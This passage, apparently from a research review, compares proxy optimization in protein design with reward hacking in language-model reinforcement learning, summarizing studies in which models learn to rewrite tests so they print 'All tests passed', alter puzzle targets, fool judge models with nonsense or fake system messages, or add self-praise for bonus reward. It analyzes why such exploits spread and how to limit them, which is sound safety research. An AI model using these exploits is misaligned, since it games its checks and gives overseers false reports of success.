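### Protein design, where a laboratory supplies the true reward

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation replaces one of them or inserts another. Researchers measure variants of a natural protein, train a model to predict the measurements, and search for sequences that the model scores highly. They then make and measure these sequences. The model is the proxy, and the number of mutations is the distance from the natural sequence.

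In *Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning* (2021), Bryant, Bashir and colleagues redesigned a stretch of 28 amino acids in the shell of AAV2, a virus used in gene therapy. They counted a variant as viable if its shell assembled and packaged DNA. They found that 58% of the single mutants were viable, compared with only three of 1,154 random variants with six to ten mutations.

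Researchers compared logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each mutation, with two types of neural network, which can also represent interactions between mutations. At every distance from 5 to 25 mutations, they generated 100 million random sequences and tested the 100 that each model scored highest. With the neural networks, nearly all the selected sequences were viable at six mutations, but viability dropped quickly beyond twelve.

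This is best-of-n with an n of 100 million, at a fixed distance from the natural sequence. Bryant and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that nearly all the candidates were nonviable. But they estimate that about 3,000 candidates at 15 mutations were viable, 30 times as many as they tested per model, so all 100 sequences chosen by a perfect model would have been viable. If a model gave top scores to just one in 10,000 nonviable sequences, these would outnumber the viable ones by more than three to one. Viable sequences become rarer with distance, so such mistakes can cause a drop without becoming more common. The ratio claim predicts this, although the models may also have become less accurate.

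Searching harder against the same models worked better. Bryant and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring sequences at each distance and put them through up to 20 rounds of single mutations, keeping the changes the model scored highest. Of the resulting designs, 58% were viable, including some with 29 mutations. Most viable designs came from viable starting points, so the search probably succeeded by staying in regions where the model's initial predictions were correct.

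The training data mattered as much as the type of model. Logistic regression trained on 9,020 variants with at most ten mutations produced designs that were more than 90% viable as far as 24 mutations out. It became unreliable when trained on either a smaller dataset of 2,868 variants or a larger one of 64,280. The larger dataset left out single mutants and consisted mostly of variants designed by a simpler model. It clearly helped one of the two types of neural network, especially far from the natural sequence. This fits the argument that a model too simple for the whole range may lose accuracy in one region when it has to fit another.

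#### Aiming for better than natural

Viability is a modest goal because the natural shell is already viable. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the antibody binding of GB1, a small bacterial protein. They trained models on nearly all of its single and double mutants, then used eight models to make 1,968 designs with 5 to 50 mutations each.

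At five and ten mutations, nearly all the designs from a linear model and a simple neural network bound better than the natural protein. More complex convolutional networks produced some working designs with ten mutations, but few that bound better than the natural protein. Beyond ten mutations, most designs did not work. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* found a similar limit in an earlier test of five GB1 designs, where only the one with ten mutations was soluble.

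In tests on existing data, however, the convolutional networks had predicted binding better than the linear model for variants with four mutations, and one of them had been best at finding the strongest binders. Good predictions slightly beyond the training data did not guarantee good designs. The researchers also trained 100 copies of one network from different random starting values. Their predictions were similar within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged further out, and some were implausibly extreme.

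The way designs failed depended on the model. Failed designs from the linear model and the simple network tended not to appear on the surface of the yeast cells that made them, a sign that they had not folded properly. Many from the convolutional networks did appear, even with 50 mutations, but did not bind. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that these networks had mostly learned the rules of folding, because mutations usually destroy binding by disrupting the fold. A folded protein usually binds if its sequence is close to the natural one, but it may not if its sequence is far away. The networks may have relied on folding as a stand-in for binding, as some reward models rely on length as a stand-in for quality.

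#### How far is a mutation?

The number of mutations is only a rough measure of distance from the proxy's training data. In *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on molecular simulations and fine-tuned it on just 64 measured variants of green fluorescent protein (GFP). They made 20 designs with five or ten mutations. All ten designs that used only mutations from the training data fluoresced. Among the designs that used only mutations absent from that data, four of the five with five mutations fluoresced, as did two of the five with ten. The samples are tiny, but they suggest unfamiliar mutations were a bigger problem than a larger number of familiar ones.

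In tests on 11 existing datasets, most models trained on single mutants ranked variants with several mutations well, with average rank correlations above 0.75. But when the training data contained only variants that performed worse than the natural protein, the correlation for better variants was below 0.3 on most datasets. Part of this drop may come from ranking within a narrower range of scores, where measurement noise matters more. Still, ranking variants that are better than every training example seems harder than ranking new combinations of familiar mutations. Developers rely on the same kind of extrapolation when they ask for outputs better than any in the preference data.

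The difficulty also depends on the protein. *Lighting up protein design*, a commentary on work by Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues, notes that machine learning was more successful at producing working variants of one fluorescent protein than of two related ones.

### Telling an uninformative proxy from a misleading one

When optimized outputs get worse with distance, comparing them with random outputs at the same distance helps to explain why. If the optimized outputs are better, the proxy is still informative, even if both are worse than the starting point. If they are equally good, the proxy has become uninformative. If the optimized outputs are worse, the proxy is misleading, because it favors outputs that are bad even for that distance.

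We can't answer this question from the gap between predicted and measured quality, because regressional Goodhart produces such a gap even when selection still improves the true reward.

The capsid and GFP experiments allow the right comparison:

| Protein and distance | Random variants that worked | Optimized variants that worked |
|---|---|---|
| AAV2 shell, 6 mutations | 0.3% (6 to 10 mutations) | nearly 100% (neural networks) |
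| AAV2 shell, 20 mutations | about 0.0001% (estimated) | over 90% (best logistic regression) |
| GFP, 5 or 10 mutations | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In every row, the proxy was still highly informative outside its training data. The target in the second row was also extremely rare. Only about one in a million random variants with 20 mutations is viable, so a policy that always produced viable ones would have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the random distribution. The logistic regression's training data included no variant with more than ten mutations, yet fewer than one in ten of its designs failed. Optimizing for a rare target need not lead to hacking if the proxy's errors are even rarer or the search avoids them.

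The failures are harder to interpret. Fahlberg and colleagues did not report results for random GB1 variants with 20 to 50 mutations, but nearly all of them would presumably fail to bind. The optimized designs couldn't do noticeably worse than that, so this experiment could show that a proxy had become uninformative but not that it had become misleading.

Comparing outputs at equal distance also can't show whether the proxy pushed the policy too far. In the example with answer lengths, all four-page answers are equally bad, so random and optimized ones would match and the reward model would look merely uninformative. Yet it scored four pages above two, which led the policy to write worse answers. Fahlberg and colleagues fixed the number of mutations before each search, so their models couldn't affect the distance. In reinforcement learning, the reward model helps determine how far the policy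 moves.

The search method itself can instead favor sequences close to known ones. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, start with a generative model of known sequences, called the prior. In each round, they draw new sequences and retrain the generative model on them, giving more weight to sequences that have a high chance of success according to the proxy and a high probability under the prior. The threshold for success rises as the search improves.

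The target is the prior restricted to successful sequences, much like the base policy with every zero-scoring output removed. This guards against the proxy's errors on sequences that are implausible under the prior, but plausible sequences that the proxy overrates remain as likely relative to real successes as they were under the prior.

### How far this carries over to language models

With text, too, a proxy can probably remain useful well beyond its training data, and its accuracy on held-out examples probably does little to predict how far. The distances themselves don't carry over, because text has no equivalent of ten mutations. Researchers also have to choose which type of shift to test. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), for example, tests reward models separately on changes in wording and changes in domain.

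Random changes ruin most proteins, so even a poor proxy can improve on random search. A language model's ordinary outputs, by contrast, are usually acceptable, so a misleading proxy has much more room to make them worse. A language model can also learn one exploit and use it on every prompt, whereas Fahlberg and colleagues deliberately chose varied protein designs for each test.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make with best-of-n. Researchers could compare the gold scores of each selected output and unselected outputs for the same prompt that are equally far from the reward model's training data, measured for instance in a text embedding. If the selected outputs scored lower, the reward model would be misleading at that distance. Reinforcement learning is harder to test this way because it can produce outputs that the base policy almost never would, so comparable outputs are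 hard to find.

A laboratory measurement can also miss the real goal. The best GB1 designs gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, but their equilibrium affinity was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the training measurements had captured how slowly the proteins let go of the antibody, rather than their affinity for it. If so, the models did optimize the measured property, but it was not quite the one the researchers wanted.

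## Training experiments that make honest success rarer

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps correct answers and equally rewarded exploits in the same ratio as the base model. Training approaches that policy gradually, if at all, and along the way the ratio shifts toward whichever behavior was more common. If honest success is so rare that an exploit starts out even slightly more common, ordinary training can produce a model that hacks almost every time.

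### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model can respond to a problem in three ways: with an exploit (probability p), with a correct answer (probability q), or with a failure. The first two earn a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. In a *softmax policy*, each behavior has an adjustable score θ, and its probability is exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over all behaviors. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind, samples behaviors and raises the scores of those that earn reward. An appendix to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives the average change in each score:

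change in θ = η · (probability of the behavior) · (its reward − average reward),

where η is the step size. The average reward here is p + q, so the exploit's score rises by ηp(1 − p − q) and the correct answer's by ηq(1 − p − q). Since log(p/q) is the difference between the two scores,

change in log(p/q) = η · (p − q) · (1 − p − q).

The more common behavior gains because training samples and therefore reinforces it more often. The ratio stops changing only when p equals q or no failures remain.

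For small steps, we can also work out how far the lead grows. Write w for exp(θ), scaled so that each w starts out equal to the behavior's probability. Training lowers 1/w at the same rate for both rewarded behaviors, because a behavior with twice the w gets twice the push but has half the 1/w. The difference between the two values of 1/w therefore stays constant. With p = 1.2% for the exploit and q = 1.0% for correct answers, it is 100 − 83.3 = 16.7. Since 1/w is always positive, 1/w for correct answers stays above 16.7, so their w can never exceed 1/16.7, or 0.06, while w for the exploit has no limit.

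| Exploits at the start | Correct answers at the start | Exploits among successes at the start | When half of all outputs succeed | When 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.0% | 55% | 94% | 99.94% |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 45% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 0.012% | 0.010% | 55% | 99.94% | over 99.99% |

The table assumes failures take so many forms that training barely changes the score of any one of them. If every failure were the same behavior, the exploit's share in the top row would rise more slowly, to 65% and then 89%.

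Both kinds of success are a hundred times rarer in the bottom row than in the top row, but their ratio is the same. The takeover is still more complete in the bottom row because training has further to go. The ratio claim therefore fails along this path, although it holds for best-of-n and for the regularized optimum. A more distant target magnifies any initial lead, so it increases hacking only if the exploit starts ahead.

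*Weight Ensembling* also proves that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, the policy eventually settles on a single rewarded behavior. A KL penalty counteracts this, but the penalty is often weak, and training often ends after a few hundred steps. How one behavior's lead grows during training may therefore matter more than where the policy would eventually settle.

The experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each problem and compares each output's reward with the group's average. It usually also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division scales the push on both rewarded behaviors by the same factor, so on average it changes the speed of the takeover but not its course. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive a drift proportional to p − q for GRPO too, and confirm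 it in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. When all three started equally likely, chance determined which one took over.

### One exploit for every problem

The discussion so far has covered only a single problem. An exploit such as overwriting the tests usually works on every problem, while each solution works on only one. In the earlier checker example, 20% of outputs are correct and 0.1% are exploits. Suppose there are 1,000 such problems, and the exploit has one score across all of them while each solution has its own. In one pass through the problems, each solution's score increases once, in proportion to 0.2. The exploit's score increases 1,000 times, each time in proportion to 0.001, for a total of 1. It therefore rises five times as fast as each solution's score, although the exploit starts out 200 times rarer.

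This is an extreme case, because real solutions share skills, so learning one often helps with others. How much it helps seems to depend on difficulty. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems and compared how correct answers to different problems would change a model's parameters. For problems that a model initially solved at least 10% of the time, these changes were similar, so progress on one problem should carry over to others. But the models never got much better at some of the harder problems (17% to 30%, depending on the model), even though they produced some correct answers to them during training. The parameter changes for these problems had little in common with those for any others.

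Correct answers to hard problems can thus be both rarer and less useful for learning to solve other problems, which would give an exploit that works on every problem a second advantage. Chen and colleagues did not include an exploit in their experiments, so nobody has yet compared how well correct answers and exploits transfer.

### Two small models that could rewrite their tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed this competition in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with automatic checkers became a standard part of training, so that the models would not have already learned to hack from it.

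The models had to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing coding. An output earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. An output could also exploit a planted loophole by replacing the function that ran the tests, though the prompts never suggested this. Each of the 200 training steps used 256 outputs, 16 for each of 16 problems.

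Training went through three phases:

- In roughly the first ten steps, many outputs rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests were real checks, and the solution that came with them did not pass.
- Until about step 25, rewriting became less common and more outputs tried to solve the problem. Few succeeded.
- After that, rewriting returned in another form. The new test function checked nothing and simply printed a message such as "All tests passed". These outputs soon dominated.

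Wu and Tang found the same pattern in both models across five random seeds. After training, Phi hacked in 99.9% of its outputs on new problems and Llama in 78.9%. With the loophole closed, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for versions trained without the loophole. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

The first phase shows that measures of exploit rarity should count only hacks that earn reward. The models often tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but training discouraged these attempts because they rarely earned reward. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the second phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which led to a better hack. A simpler explanation is that a few outputs with empty tests appeared early and became more common through the feedback described above. Counting these outputs at every early step would help decide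 between the two explanations.

#### Limiting the supply of honest reward

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest reward was scarce. To test this, they first replaced the training set with easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving problems honestly and did not return to hacking. Llama solved fewer and still returned to hacking. Scarcity can explain this result, but so could any other difference between the two models. On the harder problems, Llama was again the weaker programmer but ended up hacking less than Phi.

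Their second experiment gives better evidence because it changes how much honest reward is available but keeps the problems the same. On the easier set, they capped the number of correct outputs that could contribute to each step's update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. Without a cap, Phi had not returned to hacking on these problems.

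The formula for log(p/q) suggests why. With 256 outputs per step, a cap of 10 limits the reinforcement of correct answers to what they would get if they made up 3.9% of outputs. Suppose 30% of outputs are correct and 5% are exploits. Correct answers would then become more common relative to exploits without the cap, but less common with it.

The travel claim can't easily explain this result, because a capped run receives less total reinforcement yet hacks sooner. The cap also leaves the loophole and the model's initial habits unchanged, so the exploit is no more common at the start than in an uncapped run.

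However, the cap does not change how often the base policy succeeds. It tests the effect of scarce honest reward, the step through which a rare target would lead to hacking, rather than the effect of rarity itself. It also withholds reward only from correct answers, so the result fits both the rarity claim and the ratio claim. Separating them would take another set of runs with a matching cap on hacks.

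### Does cheating begin when honest progress stops?

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. It can pass by finding a valid expression, by changing the puzzle, or by making the test accept anything. A program can check any expression against the original puzzle, so the true reward is known exactly.

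Of eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Both began cheating around when the true reward stopped rising. The other six improved at the game instead.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. When they repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to hack within a few hundred steps, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. In both models, cheating began as the true reward fell.

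The timing in the first pair fits the idea that hacking takes over once honest progress stalls. But hacking could also cause the plateau. When a hack replaces a correct answer, the true reward falls, and this loss can cancel out the gains of a model that is still improving. A run with the loophole closed would show whether progress would have stopped at that point anyway.

Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, even though the loophole was still open. This suggests that the model that hacked could also have improved honestly. A small share of cheating examples was enough to make training favor the exploit instead.

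Differences between models also suggest that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the weakest models should hack most, but after the same fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, well under the larger Qwen models, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training may explain some of these differences.

The exploit's frequency matters too. In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and included cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% in all three cases, and it got there sooner with more cheating examples. The model had most likely been held back earlier by how rarely it produced the exploit, and presumably not by plentiful honest reward.

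### What else changes with difficulty

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on coding problems with a similar loophole and found that harder problems also led to more hacking. The model hacked in all unmonitored runs when its starting success rate was 20%, and in 60% of them when it was 49%.

The order of training problems can affect hacking even when the problems themselves stay the same. In *SimHack*, a paper mainly about predicting when hacking will take over, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) sorted coding problems by how often the initial model solved them. Training on the easiest problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. They suggest this may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with exploits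 that training has already found. If so, the order made honest reward scarce late in training without changing the average difficulty.

Rare honest success may not explain the hacking, because harder problems also differ from easier ones in other ways, and some of these differences could produce the same results.

#### Output length

Harder problems usually need longer solutions, while an exploit can be short however hard the problem is. Wu and Tang cut outputs off at 2,048 tokens, which can turn a long but promising solution into a failure. A common version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each output, so each token of a 200-token exploit has five times the influence of a token in a 1,000-token solution with the same reward. This could favor exploits even if they were no more common than correct answers.

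#### Reward variance

GRPO favors rare successes when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If a fraction s of the outputs succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s). *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also points out this scaling. A single success among 16 outputs gets 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them succeed. At these two success rates, if an exploit is equally rare on a hard problem and an easy one, its score rises nearly four times as fast on the hard one, because fewer correct answers accompany it. Without the division, it would rise only about twice as fast.

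This effect comes from the scarcity of honest success, but its size depends on the algorithm, so results with GRPO may overstate the effect under other methods. Scarcity also gives early luck a larger role in whether exploits or correct answers become more common. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates based on few successes are noisy, since a single sample may determine what the model learns from a group.

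#### How much is left to learn

*PAPO* (2026) reports that in one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from about 40% to 69% during training. GRPO learns nothing from these groups. A model that trains on easy problems may reach a high share of them sooner, so it would have had less optimization pressure after the same number of steps. It could then hack less partly because its training was less effective. Comparing runs at the same KL divergence from the base policy, rather than at the same step, would reduce this problem.

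Hard problems can also slow down honest learning where there is no loophole. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of mathematics problems at the second-highest difficulty level after training on only the three easiest levels, but 24.9% after training on all five. It did even worse after training on a random subset the same size as the easy set, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Honest success on a hard training set may therefore stay rare partly because the hard problems interfere with learning, as well as because it was rare under the base policy.

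Wu and Tang's cap avoids most of these confounds. It kept the same problems, prompts and length limit. It also reduced the learning signal, which should have delayed hacking if less effective training prevents it. The cap could have changed the variance of the rewards, depending on how the excluded outputs entered the group average, but it is still the best evidence here that a shortage of honest reward makes hacking start earlier.

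However, Chen and colleagues ran a version of training in which every group of eight outputs contained exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. There was still a gap between the hard problems on which the model improved and those on which it did not, so counting honest rewards doesn't capture the full effect of difficulty.

#### Exploits that follow failed attempts

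A harder problem may also make the exploit more common. In one example from Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to reach 57 with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several combinations failed, it changed the target to 175, the result of its last attempt. The stronger model that wrote the fine-tuning examples also sometimes cheated after failing to find a solution.

If exploits tend to follow failed attempts, harder problems make correct answers rarer and exploits more common. A comparison between easy and hard problems then can't hold the exploit's frequency fixed, even if the loophole is identical. More hacking on the hard problems would support the claim that difficulty matters, but not the claim that rarer correct answers alone cause the increase.

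One way to test this would be to make hard problems easier without replacing them. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this by giving the model the first part of a correct solution to continue, so the model can learn from many problems it otherwise almost never solves. Researchers could add a loophole to this setup and vary how much of the solution they provide. Before training, they could sample from the model to check whether the exploit stays equally common as correct answers become more frequent. If it does, any difference in later hacking would be much easier to attribute to the rarity of honest success.

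## Training experiments that make the exploit rarer or more common

A harder task can make exploits more common and honest success rarer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the task fixed and varying how often the base policy uses the exploit. One simple way is to reward an arbitrary behavior that the base policy already shows at a known rate.

### A hidden reward for one word

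In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran an experiment of this kind on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a story received hidden reward if it contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 outputs per step.

| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
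|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but training made all of them common. Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no safe level of rarity goes too far. Even at its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 stories. A word that started at one in 100,000 stories would probably never have appeared, unless other changes in the policy made it more likely, and training can't reinforce an output it never samples. Runs with more samples would reach rarer exploits.

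The exact relation between frequency and speed is uncertain, especially for the rarest words. All the starting rates match whole counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If the counts were that small, the words' true frequencies may be in a different order. "Tuesday" also fits badly into a forest story. Rewarding it changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, while rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect. The model may have needed more training to learn a kind of story in which "Tuesday" makes sense.

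Prime Intellect also found that the hidden reward varied most within groups of outputs when about half the outputs contained the word, and takes this as part of the mechanism. But a yes-or-no reward given with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is always highest at p = 50%, so this would have happened whatever caused the hacking.

The post reports one result per word, from a very small model. Prime Intellect also had a commercial interest in showing that such experiments are useful, because the post launched a program offering free training credits and prizes for them.

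### Exploits also have to earn reward

Every story with the hidden word earned the bonus, but many real exploits work only some of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied language models that check whether an answer to a math problem matches the correct one. Some of these models accept nonsense, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

They define an exploit's *exposure* as the number of rewarded exploits expected per training step:

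exposure = outputs per step × exploit's frequency × judge's acceptance rate.

In one run with 256 outputs per step, the model claimed without any working that its answer was correct in 1.4% of outputs. The judge accepted 90% of these claims, for an exposure of about 3.2 accepted claims per step. Text imitating a system message appeared in 1.9% of outputs, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. During training, the unsupported claims became common before the imitated system messages did.

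To vary how often each exploit appeared, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of exploit. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares so that every kind appeared at every level. They then trained the model for 300 steps with GRPO. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the exploit with the highest exposure always took hold first. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate was first in six of those runs, and the most frequent exploit was first in two.

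The time until an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so halving the frequency roughly doubled the time. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is better evidence that frequency affects how quickly an exploit takes hold than the word experiment was.

The exploit's frequency also affected whether hacking occurred within the 300 steps. With the most vulnerable judge on hard problems, an exploit took hold in all three seeded runs but in none of the three matching unseeded runs. Before any seeding, only 19 of 174,760 outputs contained one of the exploits, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 19.

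Blocking the most exposed exploit did not help much. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the original exploit blocked, another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure did not predict what happened after the first exploit took hold. In six runs a second exploit followed, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

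### Why a solved task can still invite hacking

Prime Intellect found that a task the model had already solved did not produce the least hacking, so a nearer target is not always safer. In a second set of experiments, the same 1B model wrote short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas", and the hidden word was "silver". The visible reward measured how well the text followed the rules.

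| What the visible task required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Following every rule at once | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Following only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| As many of all the rules as possible | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| As many of seven rules as possible | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

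Hacking came soonest when the visible task was out of reach, as the rarity claim predicts. But it also came sooner on the solved tasks than on those where the model could still improve. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two parts of the reward:

reward = (1 − w) · visible reward + w · hidden reward,

where w is the weight of the hidden word. If every output follows the rules, or none does, the hidden word accounts for all the differences in reward that training learns from.

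GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which can make the effect large. Suppose w is 0.1 and one of 16 outputs contains "silver". If all 16 get the same visible reward, that output's advantage is 3.9, the same as if the hidden word were the whole reward. If the visible rewards have a standard deviation of 0.15 and are unrelated to the word, its average advantage is only about 0.7.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. With all the rules, the visible reward rose more than with seven, so "silver" should have faced more competition and spread later, but it spread sooner. The difference may be chance, since there is only one reported figure per setting.

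#### Bonuses and substitutes

The hidden word adds to the visible reward, so a text that follows every rule can still earn more by including "silver". Many other exploits are substitutes for doing the task. For example, rewriting the tests earns nothing extra when the program already passes them.

The judge exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments are also substitutes, and they took hold less often when the base model could already solve most of the problems. The researchers compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The base model solved 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

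Training makes an exploit more common, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other outputs. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an exploit that works half the time does better than average on hard problems and worse than average on easy ones. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, which makes this good evidence for the rarity claim, although the two sets also differed in their mix of problem sources.

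So a nearer target can protect against substitutes without protecting against bonuses. Flattery and unnecessary length are usually bonuses, since an otherwise good answer can contain either.

#### Bonuses that come with good answers

The effect of a bonus also depends on whether the exploit tends to appear in good outputs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that added half a point for a planted feature, such as a certain word or praise of the answer itself. They tested four features on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

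Six of the eight combinations led to hacking, starting between step 68 and step 478. Hacking generally started later when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Self-praise had the lowest odds of appearing in good answers relative to bad ones, and hacking with it took more than 450 steps to start on both tasks. Features that accompany good answers may spread because training reinforces the whole output. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of hacking in the other two combinations to the rarity of those features, but did not test this by making them more common.

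After that, the exploit's difficulty affected how fast it spread. When asked directly, the model produced the required format in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Use of the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point.

Two more attempts by Prime Intellect to prevent hacking backfired. A rule against words containing "v" penalized "silver" but led to more hacking. Prime Intellect suggests that the rule was so hard to follow that the visible reward stopped rising. In another test, the prompt told the model not to write about metals, and hacking came earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more common from the start. Counting the word under both prompts before training would test this.

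### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Deng and colleagues collected data from 325 real training runs for SimHack, their simulator of such runs. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, meaning combinations of a starting model, an order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters solved LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes. The models could either replace the function that ran the tests or write code that worked only for the examples in the prompt. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the outputs are hacks.

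The starting hacking rate did not determine the time of onset. A policy that hacked more before training could reach onset later, and the same policy reached it at very different times under different training recipes. One possible reason is that the rate includes hacks that earn no reward. For the test-replacement loophole, Deng and colleagues counted any attempt to weaken the tests, even if it failed. Most of the early attempts in Wu and Tang's runs failed, and exposure would exclude such attempts.

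How much a hack spreads to other problems also depends on the problem where it was reinforced. With the example-based loophole, code that passed only the examples was often wrong. Deliberately writing in the expected answers was much rarer, but it eventually dominated. SimHack estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one problem increases hacking on the rest. On the problem with the largest estimated effect, one output returned the right answer for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else.

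#### How the simulator works

SimHack doesn't simulate the language model itself. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct output, a hack and anything else, estimated from samples taken before training. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe would use next and draws outcomes from their stored probabilities.
2. It compares each outcome's reward with the average for that problem, as GRPO does.
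3. It updates the probabilities for all problems, using effects learned from real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted these effects on ten runs of the 0.6B model under a single recipe. They then predicted the onset for the 4B model under eight recipes, simulating each recipe 100 times. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, predicting the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%.

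Even runs of the same recipe predicted one another's onset poorly, which shows how much chance affects it. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, most likely because no run reached the onset and Deng and colleagues recorded the final step instead. That recipe probably makes both overall errors too low. Without it, they are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack was only slightly better than the five real runs at estimating how early the onset might come in an unlucky run.

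#### More samples per problem

Increasing the number of outputs per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues point out that training is more likely to find a rare hack with more samples. If 0.1% of outputs hack and each step uses 16 problems, the chance of at least one hack in a step is 23% with 16 outputs per problem and 64% with 64.

GRPO may add to this effect on problems that the model never solves honestly. A single successful hack gets an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64, about twice as much as in a group of 16. After averaging over the group, each hack counts about half as much in the larger group, but there are four times as many hacks, so the total push towards hacking roughly doubles. Larger groups don't give this boost to a behavior that already succeeds half the time.

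However, 100 steps with 64 outputs per problem use four times as many samples as 100 steps with 16, so hacking could start at an earlier step and still take more samples overall. Comparing runs by total samples, or by how far the model has moved from the base model, would show whether larger groups make hacking more likely or just speed up training.

#### The order of the problems

Hacking also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hard problems are then all together at the end. An exploit accepted half the time would do better than average in many consecutive groups, a run that easy problems would keep interrupting if the order were mixed.

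Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four promising orders of the same problems, then trained real models with them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and before it, these models also solved slightly more problems honestly. Hacks and correct answers start at the same frequencies whatever the order, so the starting rate can't fully explain the difference.

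### Giving a model knowledge of exploits

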